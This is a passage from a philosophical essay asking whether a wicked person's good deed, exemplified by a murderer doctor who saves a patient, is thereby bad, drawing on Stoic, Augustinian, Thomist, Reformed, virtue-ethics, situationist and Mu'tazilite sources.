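The Stoics judged acts by two standards. An *appropriate act* is one that a person can reasonably justify. Diogenes Laertius, in *The Lives of the Philosophers*, gives the example of honouring one's parents. Neglecting them is inappropriate, and picking up a straw is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. The Stoics applied this standard even to plants and animals, which also do what suits their nature. A *perfect act* is an appropriate act that someone does from virtue. Translators often call this a "right act", which is confusing because what Mill or Ross would call a right act is closer to a merely appropriate one.

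In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Roman statesman Cato explains the difference on the Stoics' behalf. Returning money that someone left with you for safekeeping is an appropriate act, and returning it justly is a perfect one. An observer could not tell the two apart, since the same money goes back to the same owner. The word "justly" (*iuste*) describes how the person returns the money, not an additional act. Hans von Arnim (1903) prints the Latin in *Stoicorum Veterum Fragmenta*, his collection of Stoic texts. Cato adds that appropriate acts are neither good nor evil, and that both wise and foolish people perform them.

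Seregin (2022), in *Intentionalism and Deontology in the Early Stoic Ethics*, quotes another Stoic comparison, preserved by the Stoics' critic Sextus Empiricus. A layman may heal someone, but only a doctor heals *medically*. Likewise, anyone can honour his parents, but only a wise person does so from wisdom.

Philo of Alexandria, a first-century Jewish philosopher who borrowed much from the Stoics, discussed both examples in passages that von Arnim reprints. He wrote that bad people do some appropriate things, much as a drunk man sometimes says something sober. A man might return a small deposit only so that the owner will trust him with a larger one, which he plans to keep. Philo thought this man does an appropriate thing in the wrong way. He also thought people can do an inappropriate thing in the right way, as when a doctor lies to a patient about an operation so that the patient won't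 run away.

So far, the Stoic position is easy to accept. Like Kant's shopkeeper, Philo's trickster does what he owes the owner and deserves no admiration for it. But the trickster is planning a theft, and the Stoics also found fault with the ordinary person who returns the money simply because it isn't his.

### Why the fool is always at fault

Stobaeus, who compiled extracts from Greek authors in the fifth century, reports that Zeno, the founder of the Stoic school, and his followers divided humanity into two races, the worthwhile and the worthless. The worthwhile use the virtues all their lives and so do right in everything, while the worthless use the vices and so do wrong in everything. Seregin infers that, on this view, someone who isn't wise commits a fault when he looks after his parents, just as he does when he neglects or mistreats them.

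The argument for this traces an act back to the disposition of the person who does it. In a letter that Seregin quotes, Seneca says that an action is right only if the intention behind it is right, and that the intention is right only if the person's whole disposition is. He adds that the disposition is at its best only if the person has grasped the laws of life as a whole. The Stoics also held that a person has either all the virtues or none, and that no condition lies between virtue and vice. On this view, everything an unwise person does comes from a vicious disposition.

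Cicero has Cato explain why the result of an act can't make up for the person's lack of virtue. We call craftsmanship skilful because of how it turns out, but an act that comes from virtue is already right when the person begins it, whether or not it succeeds. Likewise, fear, grief and lust are faults even if they lead to nothing.

Gerson, in *Isa Ta Hamartemata*, explains why the Stoics find fault with a fool who does exactly what a wise person would do. He imagines someone choosing between his own desires and his civic duties, which might also bring him some reward. Even if he chooses duty, he has treated his own good and the good of everyone as separate things to weigh against each other. Gerson says that someone who always put other people's good first would be making a similar mistake. For the Stoics, the only good is the life of reason, and a wise person doesn't experience it as one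 option among several.

This is a reasonable description of what is wrong with the paid doctor. The murderer doctor doesn't seem to be weighing anything tonight, because he sees that the patient is dying and wants to help him. A Stoic would probably object to his compassion. Diogenes Laertius lists pity among the disturbances of the mind and defines it as grief at someone's undeserved distress. But this objection to his motive has nothing to do with the murders, since it would apply equally to an honest doctor who felt sorry for the same patient.

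The Stoics added that all faults are equal. Diogenes Laertius reports their comparison with a journey to Canopus, a town in Egypt. A man a hundred stades away (about eighteen kilometres) and a man one stade away are equally not in Canopus. Gerson's own comparison is that 5 and 6 are equally false answers to 2 + 2. Diogenes names Heracleides of Tarsus and Athenodorus as Stoics who rejected the doctrine, and Gerson says the school apparently gave it up later, when it stopped believing that the mind consists of reason alone.

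Neither comparison helps to show that everything a fool does is a fault. "Not in Canopus" describes where a man is, and a man far from the town can still take a step in the right direction. In the arithmetic comparison, the murderer doctor's treatment of his patient corresponds to the answer 4. If a pupil arrives at 4 by bad reasoning, his teacher can criticise the reasoning, but the answer is still correct. Gerson himself says that someone is a fool because of how he reasons, not because he reaches the wrong conclusion.

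The doctrine also applies to far more people than murderers. According to Seregin, the Stoics thought that a wise man was as rare as the phoenix and that perhaps there had never been one. They counted Plato among the vicious, along with famous members of their own school and Aristides, an Athenian the ancients regarded as a model of virtue. Their objection to the murderer doctor's rescue therefore applies to almost every other doctor's rescues too, so it doesn't support the view that his good deeds are bad because of his crimes.

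If fools can't do anything right, it is also unclear what anyone should tell them to do. Plutarch, a Platonist who wrote against the Stoics, reports their view that the law commands perfect acts and forbids faults, so it forbids bad people many things but commands them nothing, because they could not obey. He asks why the law can't tell bad people to do merely appropriate things, if wise people can. The Stoics could have answered with their account of appropriate acts. In Cicero, Cato says that all our practical deliberation is about such acts, and he discusses when it is appropriate for a fool to go on living. "Return the money" is therefore good advice for a fool as well as for a wise man. The Stoics deny only that the fool acts well when he follows it.

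### Augustine and the "splendid vices"

Clement of Alexandria, a Christian writer of about AD 200, adapted the Stoic scheme by replacing the wise man with the "gnostic", by which he meant a Christian with full understanding. According to a passage that von Arnim includes, merely saving someone is an intermediate act, neither right nor wrong, while saving him rightly is a perfect one. Clement held that everything the gnostic does is a perfect act. What the ordinary believer does is intermediate, because he doesn't yet act from understanding, and everything the heathen does is sinful. Clement's reason is that doing a good thing is not enough without the right goal.

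Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, made the right goal the centre of his argument. He came close to calling the virtues of pagans "splendid vices", though the phrase, which people often credit to him, does not occur in his writings. In *The City of God*, he says that virtues are vices if people do not direct them towards God. He includes virtues that people value for their own sake, because he thinks these are full of pride. But he also thought that the early Romans' love of glory had restrained their greed and many of their other vices, and that God had rewarded them with an empire.

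Augustine's most careful discussion is in *Against Julian*, a reply to Julian of Eclanum, a bishop who thought human nature could do good without special help from God. He says that virtues differ from vices in their ends, not in their duties. His word for a duty, *officium*, is the one Cicero uses for an appropriate act. A miser may refrain from stealing, as a just man does, but nobody would call it justice if he does so for fear of losing more than he would gain.

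Julian asked whether a pagan who clothes a naked man sins just because he lacks faith. Augustine answered that the act is a sin insofar as it does not come from faith. He thought that clothing the naked was not a sin in itself, but that taking pride in it without giving God the credit was. He then considered an unbeliever who helps from natural compassion, a case very close to the murderer doctor's. Augustine allowed that this compassion is good in itself. But he argued that an unbeliever uses it badly and so does a good thing badly, and that anyone who does something badly sins.

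Much depends on that last step, because people do good things badly in many ways that nobody would call sins, such as clumsily or late. Augustine must mean that the unbeliever leaves out something he owed to God. This view is consistent, but it doesn't count against the murderer doctor in particular, since a gentle unbeliever who had never hurt anyone would be at fault for the same reason.

Augustine rejected the Stoic view that all faults are equal. He says that God will punish Fabricius, a Roman general famous for refusing bribes, less than Catiline, a nobleman who plotted to overthrow the republic. This is because Catiline was worse, not because Fabricius was good.

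### Sinful works that it is worse to neglect

Protestant theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries took up Augustine's view. An assembly of English and Scottish theologians stated it in the *Westminster Confession* of 1646, which the Christian Reformed Churches of Australia (CRCA) still publish among their doctrinal standards. The assembly granted that the works of "unregenerate" people, whom God has not inwardly renewed, may be things that God commands and may be useful both to the people who do them and to others. But it held that these works are sinful because they do not come from a heart purified by faith, are not done in the right manner, and are not done for the right end, which is the glory of God.

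At the end of the clause, the divines add that when such people don't do these works, "their neglect of them is more sinful and displeasing unto God". So an unregenerate man who can feed a hungry neighbour sins if he does it and sins worse if he doesn't. The divines thus concede that he should feed the neighbour, because God commands it and because the alternative is worse. As with the motive claim and the paid doctor, the criticism applies to the person and doesn't change what he ought to do.

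The same chapter of the *Confession* concedes that believers' good works are also "defiled, and mixed with so much weakness and imperfection" that they could not survive God's strict judgement. God accepts them anyway, because through Christ He accepts the people who do them. So a believer's gift of food and an unbeliever's are both imperfect, but only the unbeliever's is "sinful" without qualification. The difference must come from the standing of the giver, which makes this clause one of the purest statements of the character claim. That standing doesn't depend on the person's record, since the divines say elsewhere that true believers can fall into grievous sins and continue in them for a time without ever finally falling away from grace.

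The Catholic Church had ruled against a similar view a century earlier. The Council of Trent's *Decree Concerning Justification*, of 13 January 1547, ends with a list of condemned opinions. The seventh is that all works done before justification, the process by which God makes a sinner righteous, are truly sinful or deserve God's hatred, "in whatever manner they may be done". To reject this, someone only has to believe that some of these works aren't sins, not that most of them are good.

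Trent and Westminster were closer than this suggests. The bishops agreed that nothing a person does before justification can earn it, and they condemned anyone who thought that people could become righteous by their own works without grace. The two sides disagreed over whether a work that earns nothing from God must be a sin. The same canon condemns the opinion that the harder someone tries to prepare himself for grace, the more seriously he sins. The Westminster divines thought that such efforts don't make a person fit for grace, but their remark about neglect implies that he is not better off doing nothing. Trent's next canon condemns the view that it is a sin to be sorry for one's sins, or to refrain from sinning, out of fear of hell. If fear of prison is no worse a motive than fear of hell, then Doviak's wicked man, who leaves his victim alone only because he is afraid of prison, would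 not be sinning either.

The dispute continued within Catholicism. Michel de Bay, a Louvain theologian usually called Baius, believed he was recovering Augustine's real teaching. In 1567 Pope Pius V condemned a list of propositions from his work, without naming him. One was that all the works of unbelievers are sins and that the virtues of the philosophers are vices. This is awkwardly close to what Augustine had said in *The City of God*, and Catholics went on arguing about how much of his teaching they could still repeat.

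### The argument in premises

The Stoics and the theologians disagreed about who is bad and what such people lack, but they seem to share an argument:

1. A deed is good only if it is good in every respect that matters.
2. The source of the deed in the person, and the end for which he does it, are two of the respects that matter.
3. When a bad person does something, its source or its end is always defective.
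4. A deed that isn't good is bad.

It follows that everything a bad person does is bad. The Stoics emphasised an act's source, Augustine its end, and the Westminster divines appealed to both. The fourth premise usually goes unstated, but without it the argument shows only that nothing a bad person does is good in every respect, which is much less surprising.

Aquinas is the most useful critic of this argument, because he accepts most of it.

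### Alms for the sake of show

Aquinas begins the part of his *Summa Theologiae* called *The good and evil of human acts, in general* with a principle that a defender of the character claim would welcome: "such as everything is, such is the act that it produces". He thinks a thing is good to the extent that it has everything it ought to have, and evil to the extent that it lacks any of it. A blind man is good in that he is alive, but there is something evil in his condition because a human being ought to have sight. Actions can likewise lack something they ought to have.

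He then distinguishes four ways in which an action can be good. It has some goodness just by being an action. It can be good because of its *object*, the kind of thing the person does, such as using one's own property rather than taking someone else's. It can also be good in its *circumstances*, such as the time, place and amount, and because of its *end*.

An objector argues that the end can't affect whether an action is good, because people do good things for bad ends and bad things for good ends. One man may give alms out of vainglory, the wish to be admired, and another may steal to give to the poor. Aquinas replies that an action can be good in one of the four ways and not in another. Giving alms is a good kind of thing to do, but vainglory is a bad end. An action is good *simply*, or without qualification, only if it is good in all four ways. He quotes the early Christian writer known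 as Dionysius, who says that "evil results from any single defect, but good from the complete cause". An action with such a defect is therefore good in a certain respect but simply evil.

This sounds harsh on the almsgiver, whose money still buys bread. Aquinas softens it two articles later by distinguishing the outward action from the inward act of the will. What the person does determines the kind of outward action, and the person's end determines the kind of inward act. So the man's wish to be admired is accidental to the giving of alms, but not to his act of will. Someone who praises the gift and someone who despises the giver's vanity are therefore judging different things, as Sandis would say of his donors to the battery hens.

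The maxim about a single defect is more convincing for some kinds of defect than for others. Stealing in order to give alms ruins the act, because kindness to the poor does nothing to repair the owner's loss. Vainglory seems to make almsgiving worse without ruining it, since neither the beggar nor anybody else has a complaint unless the almsgiver makes the beggar thank him in public. Aquinas can say that the man's will is worse than it should be without persuading most people that the gift is "simply evil".

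But Aquinas's theory gives very little support to the character claim, even if the maxim is true. The murderer doctor's rescue is good in its object, since he is curing a sick man. The circumstances are also good, because he uses the hospital's own drugs and gives the right dose at the right time. His end is to save the patient's life. Aquinas's four ways for an act to be good do not include the agent's having a good record or being a good person in other matters. To condemn the rescue by these standards, we would have to show that the doctor's wickedness makes it defective in one of these ways on this occasion.

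### What an unbeliever can do well

Aquinas considers whether everything a bad person does is bad in an article called *Whether every act of an unbeliever is a sin?* He regarded unbelief as a mortal sin, one serious enough to cut a person off from God's grace, so he considered an unbeliever a bad person. The opposing arguments come from the Augustinian tradition. St Paul says that whatever does not come from faith is sin. Faith directs the intention, so someone without faith can't have a right intention. And when the first thing in a series is corrupt, what follows from it is corrupt too.

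Aquinas answers that mortal sin takes away grace but does not entirely destroy "the good of nature". An unbeliever can't do works that earn a reward from God, but he can, to some extent, do the good works for which human nature is enough. He sins whenever he acts out of his unbelief, but not in everything he does. Aquinas argues that just as a believer who sins isn't acting for the sake of his faith, an unbeliever can do something good without doing it for the sake of his unbelief.

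The comparison is effective because the people who condemned all the deeds of unbelievers did not praise all the deeds of believers. If a good condition of the soul doesn't make every act good, some further argument is needed to show that a bad condition makes every act bad. The Stoics consistently held that the soul's condition settles the matter in both cases, since they thought a wise man could never commit a fault. Christians could hardly say that of believers, whom they expected to confess their sins. A defender of the single-defect maxim might reply that the cases differ, because one defect is enough to spoil an act, while a good act needs many things to be right. But a bad condition of the soul spoils an act only if it affects that act, and Aquinas denies that it always does.

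Aquinas also uses a scriptural example. The Acts of the Apostles tells of Cornelius, a Roman centurion whose alms pleased God before he had heard the Gospel. Aquinas first cites him as an unbeliever who did good, but at the end of the article he says that Cornelius wasn't really an unbeliever, because he had an implicit faith, and that otherwise his works could not have pleased God. Aquinas's argument therefore rests on his claim that natural reason can direct a person's intention towards goods that belong to human nature, even without faith to direct it towards God.

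He accepts that an act is good only if it is good in every respect, including its end. But he denies that the source or the end is always defective when a bad person acts. His opening principle, that an act resembles what produces it, doesn't commit him to that claim, because a bad person is still partly sound and some of his acts come from that sound part.

The murderer doctor's case has the same structure. He does wrong whenever he acts out of his murderousness, including when he cures patients to protect his reputation. But tonight he is treating the patient out of pity, to save the patient's life. By murdering, he may have lost every reward that Aquinas thought God gives for good works. His murders also show that something is terribly wrong with him, but they don't show that this act came from it.

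### From "not perfect" to "bad"

A defender of the universal claim can reply that the "source" of an act is the whole person, not just the motive of the moment, and the man who saves the patient is a murderer. On this reading, the third premise is true by definition, since a bad person's character is bad. But the second premise, that the source of a deed matters, then becomes doubtful. It was plausible when "source" meant whatever moved the person to act. It is much less obvious that a deed is made worse by dispositions that played no part in it, just as a man's cooking isn't made worse by his bad singing.

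The Stoics would say that virtue isn't a set of separate talents like cooking and singing, so a person can't be partly sound and partly unsound. This is their strongest argument here, but it needs its own defence. Without that argument, they can still say that the murderer doctor's kindness isn't stable. Sextus mentions some people who thought consistency was the mark of the wise man, because a layman may occasionally produce a craftsman's work but can't do so regularly. But, as with Markovits's dog-lover, this bears on how we judge the man, and what he does tonight can still be good, as a layman's one good chair is.

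Even if the second and third premises were true, the argument would need the fourth to get from "not good" to "bad". The Stoic definition of a fault shows how easy it is to take that step. In the version that Gerson translates from Stobaeus, a fault is something done "contrary to right reason", or the omission of something that a rational being should have done. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, says in a fragment in von Arnim that someone who has made as much moral progress as possible without being wise does every appropriate act. He adds that this person isn't yet happy, because his acts still lack a certain firmness. Such a person has omitted nothing that he should have done, and although his acts don't come from perfect reason, that doesn't make them contrary to reason. To count them as faults, the Stoics have to treat the absence of perfection as if it were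 opposition to reason.

The Stoics held that everything a fool does is bad because they recognised no condition between virtue and vice. But that is a claim about people's souls. Cato had already allowed, in discussing the return of a deposit, that appropriate acts are neither good nor evil. If the fool's returning the money can be neither good nor evil as a kind of act, his lack of wisdom is not enough to make his particular act evil.

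Clement applied his middle category selectively. He held that ordinary believers and heathens both lack the gnostic's understanding, but he called the believers' acts intermediate and the heathens' sinful. The Westminster divines similarly called the flawed works of believers good and those of others sinful. Neither Clement nor the divines could have relied on the fourth premise alone, because it would have condemned their own congregations too.

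Aquinas handles the step better, because for him an evil is the lack of something *due*. Blindness is an evil in a man because he ought to be able to see, but his inability to fly is not. An act can therefore fall short of the best possible act without being bad. A donor who gives a hundred pounds could have given two hundred, and a doctor who saves a life out of pity could have done it with a steadier and wiser love. The murderer doctor's rescue is bad only if it lacks something a rescue ought to have. The patient is due a competent doctor who means him no harm, and tonight he has one.

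He also wronged the people he killed, and he now owes it to their families to confess. Treating this patient doesn't meet that obligation, and if he stays silent he is doing wrong even while he treats the patient. But his silence is a separate wrong. Confessing tomorrow wouldn't make the rescue any better, and letting the patient die tonight would only add to the deaths he should confess.

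## Whether a bad person can act from a virtue

Someone may grant that the murderer doctor meant well and still deny that his rescue was kind. On this version of the character claim, a bad person can do what brave and kind people do, but his acts only look brave or kind, because he has no courage or kindness to act from.

The thought goes back to Aristotle, who drew a distinction much like the Stoics' later contrast between returning a deposit and returning it justly. In *The conditions of virtuous action as distinct from artistic production*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he defends his claim that people become just by doing just acts against the objection that anyone who does such acts must be just already. He replies that a person can write something grammatical by chance, or at someone else's prompting, without knowing grammar. Virtue requires more than grammar does. To act as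 a just person acts, someone must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and do it from "a formed and stable character".

For Aristotle, an act is just if it is the sort of thing a just person would do, whatever the state of the person who does it. By this standard, the doctor who committed murder does a kind act when he treats his patient. He also knows what he is doing and chooses it for the patient's sake. If he falls short of acting from virtue, it is because his kindness is not stable, but the same is true of anyone who is still learning to be kind. Aristotle could hardly call a learner's kind acts bad, since he thinks nobody can become good without doing them.

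So far, nothing prevents a murderer from having a stable kindness as well. Aristotle has another argument that does.

### The unity of the virtues

The argument concerns practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, which older translations call "prudence":

1. Nobody has a moral virtue without practical wisdom.
2. Nobody has practical wisdom without all the moral virtues.
3. So anyone who lacks one moral virtue lacks them all.

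In *How prudence is related to moral virtue*, Aristotle accepts that some people are naturally braver than they are fair. He calls such tendencies natural virtues and finds them even in children and animals, but he thinks they do harm without reason to guide them, just as a strong body that cannot see falls heavily. A natural virtue becomes a full virtue only when practical wisdom directs it.

Aquinas fills in the steps in *Whether the moral virtues are connected with one another*. A virtue is a settled tendency to choose well, which takes both a good end, supplied by virtue, and a good choice of means, supplied by practical wisdom. But practical wisdom has to reason from good ends, and Aristotle, in *The Intellectual Virtues*, says that wickedness deceives people about these. Aquinas rejects an objector's suggestion that someone could be wise about some matters and foolish about others,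 just as a person can master one craft without another, because the things people do are connected in a way that the things they make are not. He compares this to geometry, which someone can't learn if he is wrong about whether a whole is greater than its part, because the mistake will lead him to wrong conclusions. By this reasoning, a man who sees nothing wrong with killing his patients has made a mistake that affects all his practical thinking, and his compassion is at most a natural virtue.

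*What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue* (Bailey, 2010) sets out John McDowell's modern version of the argument that having one virtue requires having them all. Virtue should lead only to right conduct, and any situation may call for several virtues at once. A kind person with no sense of justice will sooner or later be kind to one person at another's expense, so reliable kindness requires justice and, ultimately, every other virtue. A commander can still act bravely in a battle where nobody needs his generosity, but he has the virtue of courage only if he would have known what courage required had generosity mattered too.

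The conclusion strikes many philosophers as unrealistic. Gandhi seems to have controlled his sons' lives too much, but it would be odd to infer that he lacked fortitude. Gary Watson accepts McDowell's premises but argues that they prove less than McDowell thinks. A generous person has to understand justice where it bears on generosity, but could misjudge it elsewhere without being any less generous. Watson admits that it would be strange to understand justice only where it bears on generosity, so even on his version, a person with one virtue needs a good deal of all the others.

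In *Disunity of Virtue*, Sreenivasan rejects the premise that true virtue never leads anyone astray. He argues that there are moral considerations that no virtue makes people sensitive to. If so, even a person with every virtue could do wrong, and kindness that sometimes goes wrong without justice could still be real kindness.

Other philosophers hold that the virtues are only partly unified. Toner, who defends the classical doctrine in *The Full Unity of the Virtues*, describes two versions of this view. In one, the virtues require one another only within a particular area of life. In the other, having one virtue requires only that a person be morally decent in the areas that the others govern. Barry, in *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil*, takes up Neera Badhwar's idea that someone can be generous to family and friends but not to strangers, because people can care about one area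 of life and not another.

Neither kind helps the murderer doctor much. If he had murdered business rivals, he might still have a complete kindness that extended only to patients. But his victims were patients, so it is hard to find an area of life that includes the man he saves and leaves them out. A murderer is also not morally decent. He can have the virtue of kindness only if the virtues are more separate than either view allows, and even then he is unlikely to have it. Bailey points out that some virtues are closer together than others. Kindness, generosity and compassion all require close attention to what other people are going through, so people tend to develop them together, while courage and temperance are further apart. So a murderer could more easily be brave or patient than kind.

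Even if the doctor lacks the virtue, his rescue can be good. Aquinas defines an imperfect virtue as an inclination to do some kind of good deed, and a perfect one as a habit of doing a good deed *well*. People without perfect virtue can therefore do good deeds. Most honest doctors fall short of perfect virtue, as they do of the Stoics' standard. Bailey treats full virtue as an ideal and is willing to call people kind if they are reliably so.

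Aquinas also says in *Vice and sin considered in themselves* that people use their habits when they choose to, so someone with a virtue can still commit a crime that offends against it. A single sin, even a mortal one, does not destroy a virtue acquired by practice, because one act does not create such a virtue either. Someone who killed once in a rage might still have the kindness he built up over thirty years. The murderer doctor has killed more than once, which makes it more likely that he has a vice.

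### Courage in a crime

It is harder to deny that bad people have courage, because many crimes seem to require it. In her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978), the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagines someone who commits a sordid murder for gain in the face of real danger, and asks whether we would be happy to call it an act of courage. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blogger's imaginary dialogue with her, quotes much of the passage. The murderer is certainly no coward. Cowardice would have been a second defect, but it might have prevented the murder. To show how one defect can cancel out another, Foot borrows Aquinas's remark that a blind horse is better off if it is slow.

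One solution is to deny that courage is a virtue in the murderer. Foot is reluctant to conclude this from one bad action, since his courage may also help him do good things for his family and friends. She prefers a comparison with poison, which the blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) reproduces. Arsenic is a poison, but it does not act as a poison everywhere. Similarly, courage is a virtue because of its power to produce good action, but it does not operate as a virtue when a murderer uses it for a bad end. Foot thinks this explains why people readily say that the murder "took courage" but find it strange to call it "an act of courage".

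Foot returned to the subject in 1989, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains. She allowed that a man who saves his companions during an unjust war may perform an act of courage, because the evil end is distant from what he does. She concluded that courage is mastery of fear in the pursuit of good ends, and that mastery of fear by itself may be only daring. This seems to be a change of mind, since the murderer in her earlier essay has courage and misuses it, while on the later definition he shows no courage in committing the murder.

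A reader of the 2009 post objected that a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause does exercise the virtue of courage, even if everyone else would be safer had he been a coward. The blogger answered that Foot can agree that he exercises it, since she denies only that his courage is doing what makes it a virtue. The dialogue instead argues that the murderer is a coward, because he obeys his greed rather than his conscience. But by that reasoning anyone who gives in to temptation is a coward, even if fear plays no part.

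Bailey discusses two philosophers who think the Nazi's bravery is a virtue. Daniel Jacobson says it makes him more admirable in a limited sense. Linda Zagzebski compares him to a cellist who has begun to learn proper technique and sounds worse at first, but is closer to playing well than someone who keeps to a bad method. Zagzebski thinks that if the Nazi turned his bravery to a good cause, he would be better than a well-meaning coward. Bailey replies that a trait isn't a virtue now just because it might do good under better direction. She wants to keep the word for people who get things right, though she admits she has no decisive argument and the matter comes down to intuition.

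In all of these cases, a good trait serves a bad end. The murderer doctor, however, is treating his patient to save a life, so any kindness he has is serving its usual purpose. Foot's doubts about the murderer's courage therefore give no reason to doubt the doctor's kindness. And if rescuing a comrade in an unjust war can be an act of courage, curing a patient for no wicked purpose can surely be an act of kindness.

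### Whether evil people have a good side

A defender of the character claim could limit it to evil people instead of applying it to bad people in general. In *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, Daniel Haybron argues that evil people lack any significant moral virtue and have no "good side". On his view, morality moves them little or not at all, or moves them perversely. Archer similarly thinks that an evil person has eliminated moral concerns from her character.

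Barry discusses two fictional characters whom Haybron uses as examples. Tony Soprano, a television gangster, cheats, extorts and kills, but he loves his daughter and seems to regret some of what he does. Haybron thinks he isn't evil, partly because decent people are sometimes disappointed in him, whereas nobody expects an evil person to do better. Chad, in the film *In the Company of Men*, kills nobody. He and a colleague court a deaf woman so that they can abandon her, and he enjoys her pain when he tells her the truth. He never shows any sign of goodness, and Haybron thinks he is evil.

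According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil*, most philosophers who write about evil character define it as a disposition to do evil. Luke Russell says that evil people are strongly disposed to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressuring them. He adds this condition because most people in Stanley Milgram's experiments followed a researcher's instructions to give an innocent person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, so without it his definition would make most people evil. Someone with a disposition to do evil can still be loving and kind in other ways. Todd Calder imagines Bob, who frequently tortures children for fun and also volunteers at a home for the elderly out of genuine compassion. Most people would call Bob evil, but on Haybron's view he isn't.

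Barry defends another view, on which evil people have the worst vices, such as malice and cruelty, to an extreme degree but may also have some modest virtue. He cites Hannah Arendt's report that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, helped some Jewish relatives to emigrate. He also says it would be absurd if the most spiteful and cruel man possible stopped being evil by becoming slightly more honest. Haybron could reply that any line between evil and very bad people, including Barry's line at extreme vice, will separate some who are nearly alike. Bob is a better counterexample to Haybron's view, because his compassion is not slight.

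On Haybron's view, if the murderer doctor's compassion is real and more than momentary, he isn't evil, however many people he has killed. The view implies that evil people don't act from compassion, not that a compassionate act is bad when an evil person does it. So anyone already sure that the doctor was evil in Haybron's sense should expect the rescue to have some other motive. On Russell's view or Barry's, the doctor may well be evil, in which case the rescue is a good deed by an evil man.

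### Seminarians in a hurry

All these arguments assume that people have fairly stable characters, which some psychologists and philosophers doubt. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, reported the best-known experiment on the question. They gave students at Princeton Theological Seminary a questionnaire about the nature of their religious belief. Later, each student prepared a short talk in one building and walked to another to record it. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and the others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after a priest and another religious official have passed him by. An assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

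According to SPARQ, a psychology centre at Stanford University, 63 per cent of the unhurried students stopped to help, but only 10 per cent of the hurried ones did. Darley and Batson found that the topic of the talk made no significant difference and that the questionnaire did not predict who would help. Among those who stopped, however, a student's type of religious belief was related to how he helped.

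According to *Character and Situation* (2017), the philosopher John Doris concluded from this and similar studies that the evidence does not support traditional ideas of character. He recommended that people think about situations instead. But Darley and Batson analysed results from only forty students, divided among three degrees of hurry. They mistakenly put too many in the middle group, so the 10 per cent of late students who stopped may have been a single person.

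Attempts to repeat such studies have weakened Doris's case. Alfano says in *A plague on both your houses* that the most troubling experiments, in which trivial influences such as smells or subliminal cues seemed to change people's behaviour, have replicated poorly or not at all. He cites no attempt to repeat the hurry experiment. *Who helps the samaritan* describes a later study that was modelled on it but tested whether reading benevolent Bible verses made Christian students more helpful.

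A student who is late has a reason to keep walking, so hurry is not a trivial influence. Kristjánsson's *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* lists a similar objection, based on moral dilemmas, among four standard replies to situationists such as Doris. The hurried students may have felt torn between the man in the doorway and the person waiting for them. Alfano reports research in which eight features of situations, such as whether there is a job to do, explained 24 to 74 per cent of the variation in people's behaviour, while personality traits explained 3 to 18 per cent. He points out that these features all give people reasons to act, so the finding fits the view that people respond to reasons.

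Alfano still thinks that few people have virtues or vices in the full sense. Most people's behaviour is predictable, but their traits are at best "low- or medium-fidelity", meaning roughly that someone is honest more often than not, or in some settings and not others. Darley and Batson mention a 1928 study by Hartshorne and May, in which people who were honest in one situation were not especially likely to be honest in the next.

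If Doris is right, the murderer doctor has no general badness that could produce the rescue, just as an honest doctor has no general goodness. If most people have mixed traits, the murderer doctor may have some too, and his pity for this patient could be as real a part of him as whatever led him to kill the others. Either way, the character claim's inference from "he is a bad man" to "this deed has a bad source" fails. But Darley and Batson studied seminarians, and a man who has killed several patients may be much more consistent than most people, so their results are no reason to trust him.

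## Whether wrongs cancel good deeds

The murderous doctor's rescue can be a good deed even if his murders cancel whatever reward it earned him. Christian and Muslim theologians worked out in detail how this might happen. They believed that God rewards good deeds and punishes sins, and nearly everyone has done both.

### Deadened works and dead works

Aquinas discusses this in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* called *The recovery of virtue by means of Penance*. He thought that good works earn eternal life only if people do them from charity, the love of God that comes with grace. Someone who then commits a mortal sin loses grace, and the sin *deadens* the earlier works. Aquinas uses the word as a metaphor for keeping a thing from having its proper effect. Penance removes the obstacle, and the works revive. Good works done in a state of mortal sin are *dead* from the start, because they don't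 come from charity, and penance cannot bring them to life.

Suppose the murderer doctor saved one patient out of charity in March, committed his first murder in June, saved another patient out of pity in September, and repented in December. On Aquinas's view, he regains his heavenly reward for the March rescue but will never receive one for the September rescue.

Aquinas considers the objection that the murder in June could not affect the March rescue, because what no longer exists cannot change. He replies that although the act itself passes away, a sin leaves guilt and a deed done in charity leaves merit, which lasts because God goes on accepting the deed. The murder keeps the doctor from receiving his reward but does not change what he did. Aquinas also relies on the fact that the past cannot be changed to explain why the September rescue can't revive. It would have to come from charity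 to earn eternal life, and the doctor cannot go back and do it from charity.

Another objector says that God would be unjust to withhold a reward that someone had earned. Aquinas answers that people can justly forfeit, through their own fault, even things they already have. In his view, a mortal sin blocks the reward because the sinner has freely turned away from God, not because the sin outweighs the good works. A single mortal sin therefore blocks the reward for a hundred good works as completely as for one.

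Aquinas thinks God may still repay dead works with good things in this life, or judge the person less severely. He cites Augustine on a schismatic, a Christian who has broken with the Church, who suffers rather than deny Christ and will be judged less severely for it. Someone who doesn't share Aquinas's beliefs about grace has little reason to rank the two rescues so differently, since in both the doctor helped a dying man because he cared about him. But the distinction between a deed and what it earns doesn't depend on those beliefs.

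### Ten units against five

The Mu'tazilites were a school of Muslim theologians who thought that reason could discover moral truths. According to *Moral Agents and Their Deserts*, the idea that people deserve reward or punishment through their acts was central to their ethics. They also believed that reward and punishment are everlasting and unmixed, and that reward brings honour while punishment brings contempt. As Günel (2017) explains in *A Critical Approach to Ehbat and Takfeer Opinions of the Mutazila*, it seemed impossible for one person to receive both. So the Mu'tazilites held that sins can cancel the reward for good deeds (*ihbat*) and that good deeds can cover sins (*takfir*).

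Abu Ali al-Jubba'i and his son Abu Hashim, who led the school at Basra one after the other in the late ninth and early tenth centuries, disagreed about how wrongs and good deeds cancel each other. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *JOBBĀʾI*, Abu Ali held that the larger amount of reward or punishment simply cancels the smaller, while Abu Hashim held that God deducts the smaller from the larger, a procedure called *muwazana*, or weighing.

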